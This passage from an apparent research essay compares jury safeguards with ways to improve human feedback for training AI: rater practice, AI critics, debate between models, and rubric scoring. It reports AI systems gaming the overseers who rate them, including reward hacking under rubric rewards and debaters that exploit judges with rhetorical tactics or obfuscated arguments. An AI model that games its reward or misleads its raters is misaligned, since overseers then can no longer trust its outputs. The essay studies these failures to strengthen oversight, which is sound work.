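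Warning raters about particular answers, as New Jersey judges warn jurors about particular flaws in evidence, would also affect how they compare the answers. But a developer whose software can already identify the misleading answer has less need for the rater's opinion.

### Teaching people how to compare

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether people can learn to judge by a chosen standard. Participants watched a vehicle take two routes across a grid and chose the better one. Each move lost a point, each coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. One standard, called partial return, favours the route that has collected more points so far. Another, called regret, favours the route with fewer bad decisions, even if it hasn't reached the reward yet. An algorithm designed for one standard will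 give wrong results when people use the other.

In one experiment, participants learned to calculate partial return or regret, saw a worked example and practised with feedback. They then compared 50 pairs of routes. Their choices were much closer than a control group's to the standard they had learned. When another set of participants moved on to a new game with different rewards, the training in partial return carried over, but the training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired by then because regret was so laborious to calculate.

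The team also tried changing only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and only the question about outcomes reliably shifted choices towards its intended standard. In a version of the game that involved chance, a third wording reliably shifted choices towards a standard the researchers had not intended.

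Each of these groups had only nine or ten people, and the game is far simpler than judging a chatbot's answer. Participants also knew the rules for scoring points, whereas a rater often can't tell whether an answer deserves any. People can also follow a standard and still be wrong. When participants were trained to judge by partial return, the reward functions learned from their choices did worse than the control group's, which the team attributes to a weakness of partial return itself.

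The experiment still shows a way around the problem with general doubt, because changing what people compared also changed the difference between the two options. A developer could replace "Which answer is better?" with "Which answer would you rely on if a mistake had serious consequences?", but would have to test the wording, since people may interpret it in an unexpected way. They may do the same with written guidelines. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which raters had wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and often reached different judgements.

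### Practice with known answers

Practice with feedback addresses several reasons why warnings fail. A rater who picks the confident answer and then learns that it was wrong sees the bias in her own judgement. After many items, she can also get a sense of how much to correct for it. Sah and colleagues' experiment with advisors is somewhat encouraging, because confidence mattered little once people learned after each guess how accurate the advice had been. But those people were learning about a particular advisor, and a rater needs a skill that works on answers from any source.

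Courts could hardly offer jurors this kind of practice. A juror might practise on old cases in which DNA evidence later settled the facts, but each case would take hours, and the juror would use the skill only once. Practice is more worthwhile for a developer's raters, who can use the skill on thousands of comparisons. The developer can also give them the explanation before the first item and repeat it when their performance slips.

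Developers can also find out whether the training worked by randomly assigning some raters to it and giving everyone the same test. They could tell little from a single rater's result. If she improved from 60% to 70% correct between two sets of 100 pairs, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 points. With 50 raters, it would be about two points if their errors were independent.

The choice of practice items matters as much as the feedback. Suppose the developer wants raters to stop trusting a confident tone, and makes the confident answer wrong in every practice pair. Raters can then score 100% by always picking the hedged answer. If the confident answer is right in 60% of real pairs, that habit makes them wrong 60% of the time. An evenly split practice set would teach raters to ignore tone, even though tone carries some information in real pairs. The confident answer should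 therefore be wrong about as often in practice pairs as in real ones, and the developer would have to update the practice set as training changes the model.

Like the scoring rule for confidence, practice requires questions with known answers. A developer can make it more like real work by choosing questions whose answers raters can't easily look up, so that they have to judge the explanation. It is uncertain whether the skill would then transfer to advice or open-ended writing, since even in the grid game only the easier of the two standards transferred to a new setting.

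## Cross-examination, opposing experts and debate

Warnings and training leave people to find the flaws in an argument themselves. Courts also rely on an opponent to point them out. A lawyer who will lose if the jury believes a witness has a strong incentive to look for weaknesses that a lay person would miss. A developer could easily give raters similar help by having one AI system criticize another's answer.

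### The court's theory

The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. The court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials, a role they still have according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). The court trusted "vigorous cross-examination" and opposing evidence to expose any bad science that judges let through. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore had called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", a claim that *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) quotes and then tests.

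Cross-examination can expose a flaw in an expert's evidence only if the lawyer notices it and asks about it, and the jurors understand why it matters. Lawyers often fail to do their part. Austin gave 95 lawyers a case in which an expert had used an intelligence test. They rated an unreliable test lower than a reliable one, but didn't write questions that would have exposed the problem to a jury. In an earlier experiment that Kovera recounts in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, lawyers questioned the design of a sound study as often as that of a flawed one, and 95% of them would have asked the judge to exclude the expert, whatever the quality of the research.

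An AI critic may well find more flaws than a lawyer with no scientific training, but whether raters can use a good criticism matters more.

### What jurors do with a good criticism

Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), in *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, had students judge a case about a hostile workplace. An expert described an experiment that either did or didn't measure what it was supposed to. The opposing lawyer then either attacked her qualifications or asked informed questions about her methods. The informed questions did not make the students more sensitive to the quality of the research. The students judged the research by whether other scientists accepted it and whether the experiment resembled a real workplace.

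Austin and Kovera (2015) tested a more thorough cross-examination with a flaw that was easier to spot, a missing control group. Student mock jurors who heard the informed questions rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one. It is less clear how much the questions helped, because Austin's dissertation gives two incompatible accounts of the students who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials. In one account, these students rated both studies equally highly. In the other, they rated the flawed study lower, and the informed questions only widened the gap. The second account fits the earlier finding that a missing control group is the one flaw mock jurors tend to notice unaided.

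A similar cross-examination didn't help when the flaws were harder to understand. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises an experiment with 192 mock jurors, in which the expert admitted under questioning that her expectations could have biased an intelligence test, or that the test was only moderately reliable. The jurors still didn't judge the test any better. They had heard about the flaw from the expert herself, so their difficulty was in understanding its implications.

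Salerno and colleagues had more success with their mock trial about industrial chemicals, in which one expert had better research than the other. All 192 students heard lawyers attack both experts' credentials and fees. Half also heard that the weaker study had no control group, gave rats unrealistic doses and had not passed peer review. After discussing the case in groups of six, these students rated the better expert 1.55 points more credible than his opponent on a six-point scale, compared with 0.40 points among the others. This was a gain in sensitivity, because trust in the better expert didn't fall. But before the discussion the gaps were only 0.07 and −0.24 points respectively, and the two halves' average verdicts never differed by more than about one point on a 22-point scale.

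Attacks on an expert can also work when they expose no fault. Austin describes a mock trial by Kassin and colleagues in which a lawyer asked an expert a question that implied something discreditable about him. The expert lost credibility even if he denied the implication or the lawyer withdrew the question.

Opposing experts have done worse than cross-examination. In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera that Austin reviews, a defence expert in a child abuse case presented research that was sound, lacked a control group or contained a confound. Some mock jurors also heard a prosecution expert, who either criticised those methods or ignored them. Hearing the prosecution expert led to more guilty verdicts, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or the prosecution expert had criticised it. It made jurors more sceptical without making them more sensitive to the quality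 of the research. A year later, Levett and Kovera found that an opposing expert who addressed the methods helped people notice a missing control group, but this didn't affect their verdicts. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, concluded from three experiments that a traditional opposing expert makes jurors doubt experts in general.

An opposing expert can remove the benefit of the first expert's testimony. In a study by Cutler and Penrod, one expert on eyewitness memory made mock jurors more sensitive to how well the witness had seen the crime. That sensitivity disappeared when another expert disputed the research.

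Kovera reports that opposing testimony did help when the expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and explain how it invalidated the other expert's conclusion. Most opposing experts leave jurors with two conflicting claims to take on trust. Jurors then doubt both experts, and in a pairwise comparison that doubt would cancel out.

### Debate as a way to train AI

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed an adversarial method for training AI systems. Two systems defend different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

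In the earlier example of the online shop, one debater might argue that slow new pages drove phone users away. The other might argue that nobody left and that the new phone pages don't count visits. At this point the judge has two coherent stories and no way to choose between them.

The second debater then points out that sales to phone users should have fallen if so many of them had left, and quotes records showing that sales didn't fall. The first debater can dispute the quotation, but the judge can settle that by looking at one line of the records. A better reply is that only people who never bought anything gave up on the slow pages. To test which explanation is right, the second debater proposes checking the web server's own log of every page it sends out, which doesn't depend on the missing program. If the log shows as many requests from phones as before, the first debater has lost.

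The judge didn't need to know how visit counters work, because each reply narrowed the dispute until it depended on a fact an outsider could check. Irving and his co-authors also showed mathematically that in an idealised debate, where both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. Mathematicians believe this class is far larger than the class of problems the judge could solve alone.

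*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) presented debate in ordinary language only as a proposal. Its one experiment used images of handwritten digits, so it didn't show how well debate would work with real judges and debaters. Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that debate's success would depend on how people reason, and that researchers could start testing this immediately with human debaters.

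### Trials with human judges

The first trials of debate in ordinary language failed. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used the same kind of long passages as Wen and colleagues. People who hadn't read the full passage were no more accurate when shown one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. A follow-up study added a round of rebuttals, which didn't help either. Short extracts from the passage, given as evidence, did improve accuracy.

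In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues gave evidence a larger role. Their judges saw only the short quotations from the passage that the debaters chose to reveal. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. A program marked each quotation that matched the passage word for word, so a debater could still quote selectively but couldn't pass off an invented quotation as genuine.

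In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 rather than on fiction. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who doubted it. The debaters cited research, and judges could question them over three rounds. Judges who accepted the consensus switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. For judges who doubted the consensus, debate's advantage over the adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

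*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent trial. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

| Trial | What debaters could draw on | Accuracy in the comparison group | Accuracy after debate |
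|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations from a hidden passage | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden passage | 60% (question only) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited research | 60.0% (single adviser) | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | A stronger model's knowledge | 48.8% (single adviser) | 57.6% |

The gain in the second row is large partly because the comparison group saw only the question. These people knew nothing about the passage, so even quotations without any argument would have helped them.

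The result in the last row is less certain than the figures suggest. The judges in Carro and colleagues' debates improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they started below chance, and guessing again at random would have brought them to 50%. There were only about 90 of these judges and 80 with a single adviser, so the difference in final accuracy between the two groups has a margin of error of about 15 points. Another group read the debates and improved from 52.0% to 63.0% before discussing them. That gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it was in the same direction.

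Debate seems to help when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and can show it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debaters with no extra information did not reliably help judges do better than they did unaided. They also cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters can show what they know with verified quotations. These aren't essential, since the debaters in the 2026 human trial had none, but the gains were larger in the trials that used them.

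### Two answers or an exchange

These trials don't show whether the rebuttals help or whether judges just benefit from hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues describe the single adviser as a simulation of RLHF. But a rater making a pairwise comparison already sees two answers, so debate could beat a single adviser without beating current practice.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of the sessions where he was right and 63% of those where he was wrong, which gives a sensitivity, d′, of 0.99 − 0.32 = 0.67. If people with that sensitivity saw a right and a wrong argument side by side, the formula used earlier, Φ(d′/√2), gives a rough estimate that they would choose the right one 68% of the time. Judges of the debates chose correctly 70% of the time.

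Most of debate's advantage over the adviser could therefore have come from seeing two sides, with the exchange adding little. This estimate depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory and has a margin of error of several points. A proper test would compare the accuracy of raters who see two independent answers arguing for different conclusions with that of raters who see the same two answers with rebuttals.

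### Critiques shown to raters

In a simpler arrangement, closer to cross-examination, a model lists an answer's faults and the rater reads the list before judging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

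In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language-model critics to find errors in computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and people preferred the critics' comments on naturally occurring errors to comments written by humans in 63% of cases. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and made fewer false reports.

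False alarms matter as much as missed errors when a rater can't check the criticism. Suppose a critic flags a share h of wrong answers and a share f of right ones. The rater compares a right answer with a wrong one, rejects whichever has a flag, and guesses if both or neither have one. The chance of choosing correctly is

h(1 − f) + ½[hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = ½ + ½(h − f).

Only the difference between the two rates matters. Park and colleagues tested AI judges on spotting missing steps in reasoning, and the results show how a more aggressive critic can be worse.

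| Instruction to the AI judge | Faulty reasoning flagged | Sound reasoning flagged | Rater's accuracy by this formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for errors from a list of types | 79% | 20% | 80% |
| Look specifically for missing steps | 90% | 50% | 70% |

A developer who chose the critic that found the most errors would pick the wrong one. If the rater can check what the critic has flagged, a false alarm wastes the rater's time but needn't produce a wrong label. A critique should therefore quote the faulty passage and explain how the fault affects the conclusion, as the expert with the visual demonstration did. An accusation without that support could lower the rating of a sound answer, just as the lawyer's question hurt the credibility of the expert who denied it.

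### When the better advocate is wrong

Lawyers sometimes win cases they ought to lose, and a debater rewarded for winning has no direct incentive to be truthful. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), an AI system debated policy against strategies that people had written. It won eight of ten rounds supporting the proposal and nine of ten opposing it. An AI judge decided the rounds, and policy questions seldom have a provably right answer, but the system won so often on both sides that its success evidently came from debating skill rather than the merits of its side.

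Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 judges read one debate but not the story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical tactic (anchoring, extra length, professional jargon or logical fallacies) and left the other side's unchanged.

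The tactics moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether it was right or wrong. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was precise enough to rule out chance. Tactics used at random would probably have less effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. But a debater in training would also select tactics that work, and could do so for much longer.

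If the judges were otherwise evenly split, 8.6 points would correspond to a lead of about 0.35 in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the right answer would normally win 70% of debates, it would win 62% when only its opponent used such tactics and 77% when only its defender did. If both used them equally well, the advantages would cancel, as they do with two well-told stories, and the right answer would still win 70%.

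This is why debate proposals usually set a model against a copy of itself. When debaters are equally skilled, greater skill may even help the judge, because the debaters can expose each other. Michael and colleagues found that judges of debates were more accurate when the debaters were people than when they were the weaker AI systems of the time. Judges with a single adviser, however, were less accurate when the adviser was more skilled. Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive made human judges more accurate.

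Even when two debaters are equally skilled, one position can be easier to argue. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that its opponent knows it contains an error but can't find the error to show the judge. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Theorists have proposed rules that would make this strategy fail, but the human trials barely tested the problem because they used short arguments about questions whose answers the opponent usually knew.

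Researchers have also begun to test training on the results of debates, mostly with AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment they cite, it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. Debate seems to weaken the incentive to mislead without removing it.

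### What raters could use, and what it costs

Feedback collection can reproduce the conditions of the successful trials for some questions. When an answer is about a document, a program or a set of records, software can match its claims to a source, so each side can quote evidence that a rater can check. Advice often depends on judgement instead, and debaters would then resemble opposing experts who merely contradict each other. The two sides must also defend different conclusions, and at least one must know more than the rater.

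The main expense is the rater's time. Rahman and colleagues' judges took about 11 minutes per claim. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. At that hourly rate, an 11-minute debate costs $3.30 and a three-minute comparison costs 90 cents, excluding the cost of running the models.

Whether the extra money is well spent depends on how accurate raters are without help. The number of votes needed to identify the better answer with a given certainty is roughly proportional to

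p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²,

where p is the chance that a single vote is right. If debate raises p from 60% to 70%, one vote after a debate is worth about 4.6 ordinary votes, which would cost $4.10, so the debate is slightly cheaper. If raters were already right 65% of the time, it would replace only about two ordinary votes, worth $1.70. The calculation assumes that raters err independently. Debate is most valuable where most of them share a mistake, which extra votes can't correct, provided the exchange gives them something they can check.

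Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model would save most of this money, but results so far are inconsistent. In Carro and colleagues' trial, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered 85% of questions correctly before reading the debates. Afterwards, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance.

A developer could also reserve debates for disputed cases. A critic would first examine both answers, and the rater would see only the criticisms that quoted a specific fault. If the critic found serious faults in both answers, or the rater couldn't tell whether a criticism was fair, the answers' defenders would reply. Most comparisons would take a minute or two longer than now, and a minority would take the full 11 minutes. If one comparison in ten went to debate and the rest took four minutes, the average would be 4.7 minutes,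 or $1.41 at the same rate.

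## Verdict forms, rubrics and written reasons

Debates and critiques give raters more to read. Courts can instead leave the evidence as it is and change the form on which jurors record their decision. Some forms split the decision into separate questions, and some require written reasons. Developers use both with raters, though there is little evidence that either makes people more accurate.

### General, special and reasoned verdicts

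Most American juries return a general verdict. They deliberate in private and announce who wins, without explaining why. In a special verdict, which American courts use only in civil cases, jurors answer factual questions and the judge works out the winner from their answers. In an intermediate form, the jury answers questions and also decides who wins. Spanish juries return a reasoned verdict. They vote on a list of factual questions and, for each one, name the evidence they relied on and briefly explain their answer.

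Supporters of separate questions argue that an overall decision lets jurors use a general impression to make up for missing proof. A juror who dislikes a defendant can find him liable without noticing that the plaintiff never proved he acted with malice. If the form has a question about malice, the juror has to consider whether the plaintiff proved it. Opponents reply that the parts of a case support each other, and that jurors who take them one at a time may lose track of the story that connects them.

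### One case on different forms

*Diverging Decisions?* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025) tested these forms with a defamation case. A maid sued her former employer for telling a country club, where she had applied for work, that he suspected her of stealing jewellery. The jewellery later turned up in his home.

In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary online. One group gave only a general verdict. Another answered four questions: whether the plaintiff had proved that the statement was defamatory, that it injured her, and that the employer acted with malice or reckless disregard, and whether the employer had proved that the statement was true. She won only if they answered yes to the first three and no to the last. The other two groups gave a general verdict and wrote down the support for each side, either before or after deciding.

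Only 27 of the 71 people with the special form (38%) gave the answers that made the employer liable. Across all four groups, 66% found for the plaintiff, which implies about 76% in the other three groups. The question about malice accounts for much of the gap. About two-thirds of the special-verdict group accepted that the statement was defamatory and that it injured the plaintiff, and 83% rejected the defence that it was true, but only 49% found malice or recklessness. Eight people decided every question except malice in her favour, and with a general form they could still have found for her.

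If the four answers had been unrelated, 19% of people would have given answers that made the employer liable. Twice as many did, so people who accepted one part of the claim tended to accept the rest. Some of this is logical, because a statement can't injure anyone if nobody made it. But the same pattern would appear if people answered from an overall impression, so asking separate questions doesn't guarantee that people judge each one independently.

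In the second experiment, juries listened to a 75-minute trial and deliberated by video call. The paper's abstract gives 292 participants, but after exclusions the analysis covered 220, in 49 juries. Of the 22 juries with a general verdict, five found for the plaintiff, nine found for the defendant and eight could not agree. The other 27 answered the four questions with reasons for each answer, and only two found for the plaintiff. But the general-verdict juries had to be unanimous while the others decided by majority, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the voting rule.

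The plaintiff's race or ethnicity had no detectable effect on verdicts in either experiment. In the first, the researchers signalled race only by name, and 44% of participants failed a question about it. In the second, they added photographs, and before deliberating, jurors proposed about 2.5 times as much money for the Latina plaintiff, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Since the researchers detected no bias against minority plaintiffs in the verdicts, they couldn't test whether a form reduces it.

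The experiments also can't show which form was more accurate, because the case was deliberately ambiguous and had no strong and weak versions, so sensitivity can't be calculated. Burd and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous case should divide juries about evenly, and that the structured forms may therefore be unfair to plaintiffs. This standard is doubtful, because a plaintiff has to prove her case and should lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Even by that standard, the special form came closer to an even split in the first experiment, with 38% against 76% for the other forms. The form may have led participants to apply a legal requirement that others overlooked, or people may not have realised that a single "no" would decide the case. Jurors who used the structured form in the second experiment were more confident in their verdicts, but that doesn't settle the question.

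The earlier results that Burd and colleagues review are mixed. Wiggins and Breckler found in 1990 that a special form left decisions about liability unchanged but raised damages. In criminal cases, Sood had some mock jurors answer a sequence of questions before their verdict. These jurors acquitted more often in one case, but understood the law no better. In a mercy-killing case, the general form led to more convictions for a lesser crime if the defendant was Christian, but not if he was Muslim. A developer who changes the form can therefore expect judgements to change, but can't predict the direction.

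### Judging step by step or at the end

Separate questions also affect when people form an opinion. In two experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie had some participants judge a case once, after all the evidence, and others after each block of it. The first group reasoned in line with the story model, while the second started from their previous judgement and adjusted it, as in the adjustment account of anchoring.

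Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared two ways of judging evidence, using a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose conviction for killing her baby sons was quashed in 2003. Their 159 participants read four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Some estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and others after each set of four. Among those who judged piece by piece, the final estimate averaged 67% if the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% if the defence's did. The order made no detectable difference among those who judged whole sets.

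Yet the piece-by-piece judgements were closer to Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a belief:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if guilty) / P(evidence if innocent).

Participants estimated both probabilities, and the researchers used those estimates to calculate what their belief should have been. When people judged the evidence piece by piece, their beliefs did not differ reliably from the calculated ones at any stage. People who judged whole sets of evidence and saw the prosecution's first ended at 50%, although their own estimates implied 63%.

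These findings seem to conflict, because multiplying the same numbers in any order gives the same result. Participants may have judged a piece of evidence to be stronger when it came later, or small departures from the rule may have added up. Participants who followed Bayes' rule were consistent with their own estimates, but those estimates may have been wrong.

Raters face the same choice when they assess a model's reasoning. A rater who judges only the finished argument may accept a weak step because the whole fits together. A rater who scores every step can judge each on its merits, but if she keeps a running opinion, she may give the last steps too much weight. She may also overlook a missing step, because she scores only what is written. In a second experiment by Qiao and Lagnado, 93 people judged the first set one piece at a time and the second set as a whole, and the order effect was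 no longer detectable.

A developer could have raters score each step without giving a running total, then ask them whether anything is missing, and use a program to combine the scores. The program would account for how small doubts accumulate, which people easily overlook. If a conclusion depends on ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the conclusion has only about a 60% chance, even though no single step looks doubtful.

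### Reasons before and after the choice

Asking for reasons may prompt less thought than it seems to, because most forms ask for them after the decision. By then people have often interpreted the evidence to fit the answer they prefer. Burd and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors did this even when a judge warned them not to. People also have limited insight into what influenced them, so they give a reason that would plausibly justify the choice.

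Written reasons may work better when they come before the decision. Burd and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Liu in which emotion had much less influence on judges in China who wrote their reasons before deciding, while writing them afterwards did not help. In Burd and colleagues' own first experiment, writing reasons made no clear difference, whether before or after the decision. But their defamation case aroused hardly any emotion, so there was little emotional influence to correct. Neither experiment tested cues such as length or a confident tone.

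In a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, raters give every reason after the judgement it explains. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters. Raters first score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and explain the helpfulness score. They then choose the better answer and justify the choice in a sentence or two, which must begin by stating which answer is better.

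Raters' written reasons are a poor test of whether a cue affected their ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, only 5.9% of the written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned features related to sycophancy, which the paper takes as a sign that its guidelines kept raters focused on substance. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people who had first said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality. Length, formatting and refusals, which were not among the seven, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text measures of the seven qualities were. People's reasons matched the qualities they perceived better than they matched the features the researchers measured. A rater can therefore sincerely call an answer informative when its length created that impression.

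The HelpSteer3 data seem to contain such an influence. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English comparisons and tested it on pairs of right and wrong answers. It scored the right answer higher 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was long. For a reward model built from the same language model but trained on the multilingual comparisons, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The difference therefore probably comes from the comparisons, although the English raters had given separate scores and written reasons too.

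### Whether separate scores stay separate

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on ratings of particular qualities. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses it to explain why people mistake fluent text for truthful text. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters' scores for correctness correlated at 0.94 with their scores for overall helpfulness, compared with 0.50 for coherence and 0.06 for verbosity. The correctness scores therefore gave developers little information beyond the overall scores.

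Correct answers may be more helpful, or raters may assume that an answer they like is correct (the halo effect). Raters in Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's study missed factual errors in assertive answers, which suggests that the halo effect plays some part.

Separate scores don't reliably improve agreement either. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but only after discarding the votes that disagreed most. Each comparison had three to five raters, who voted from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is). If five raters gave 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the dataset would keep the first three votes and record a clear preference for the second answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) counted every vote in 5,651 plain comparisons of research reports and found that pairs of experts agreed 71.4%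 of the time.

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who graded students' answers agreed more about overall performance than about individual criteria. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics. They may have agreed more about overall performance partly because some errors on separate criteria cancel out in a total.

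Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared human and AI judgements of how well answers followed instructions. They used a rank correlation, on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with people's. Splitting the judgement into separate yes-or-no questions did not improve agreement. The correlation was 0.46 when GPT-4o received each question in its own request, but only 0.17 when it received them all together, so that one answer could influence the next. GPT-4o also said yes too readily when it received the questions together.

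A developer could apply this to people by giving each criterion to a different rater. A rater's score for style then couldn't affect her score for correctness, because she would give only one of them. But the person checking correctness would still see the style, so this wouldn't remove the effect that Hosking and his co-authors found.

### Meeting the criteria without being right

When developers train a model with a rubric, the reward in its simplest form, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) sets it out, is

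reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Unlike a special verdict, this is a sum, so an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained small language models on medical and scientific questions, with an AI judge deciding which criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models then checked the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. Often a rejected criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. With a stronger judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges were stricter than human experts, so people may also be lenient about partly met criteria.

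Even accurate marking did not solve the problem. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way it could be wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a standard disclaimer can satisfy a criterion about advising the user to see a doctor, without any real thought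 about safety. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the weights, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. All their judges were AI models, but such judges usually favour longer answers, which makes the panel's preference for the untrained model's shorter answers more convincing.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Removing criteria may stop a model from exploiting a particular one, but it can't add a correctness check that the rubric lacks.

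### One answer scored both ways

The earlier reply to the online shop's owner, which wrongly attributed the fall in visits to slow new pages, shows how an overall score differs from a list. A rater without the sales records might give the reply an overall score of 4 out of 5 because it is coherent.

Suppose the developer instead uses four criteria. The reply should explain why the fall began straight after the launch (weight 3), why phones were worst affected (3) and why visits stayed low (2), and it should suggest a way to check the cause (2). The reply meets the first three. The developer then adds a fifth criterion, that the stated cause is correct, with a weight of 5.

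| How the rater scores the wrong reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall impression | 4 out of 5 |
| Four criteria | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Five criteria, judging the cause by how well it fits | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| Five criteria, after reading the sales records | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| Correct cause compulsory, after reading the sales records | 0 |

Adding a question about correctness raises this wrong answer's score if the rater can't check it. A rater who has the records can answer that question accurately. A brief correct reply that explained only the timing and the phones would score 0.60 on four criteria, below the wrong answer. Adding correctness as a fifth criterion, judged with the records, would raise the reply's score to 0.73 and put it above the wrong answer.

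Making correctness compulsory, as a special verdict would, stops a wrong answer from earning credit for its other qualities. But when raters make mistakes, compulsory criteria can also fail good answers. If all five criteria were compulsory and a rater judged each correctly 90% of the time, even a perfect answer would pass only 59% of the time. A developer would do better to make only correctness compulsory, and only for questions where the rater has the records or other evidence needed to check it.

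## Group deliberation, pooled votes and the choice of raters

A verdict form is meant to improve each juror's judgement. Courts also rely on having several jurors, because a witness who fools one may not fool the other eleven. Rating projects often collect several votes on a comparison too, but the raters seldom talk to each other. Adding more people helps when they make different mistakes, so it helps less with a persuasive answer, which tends to lead them all to the same mistake.

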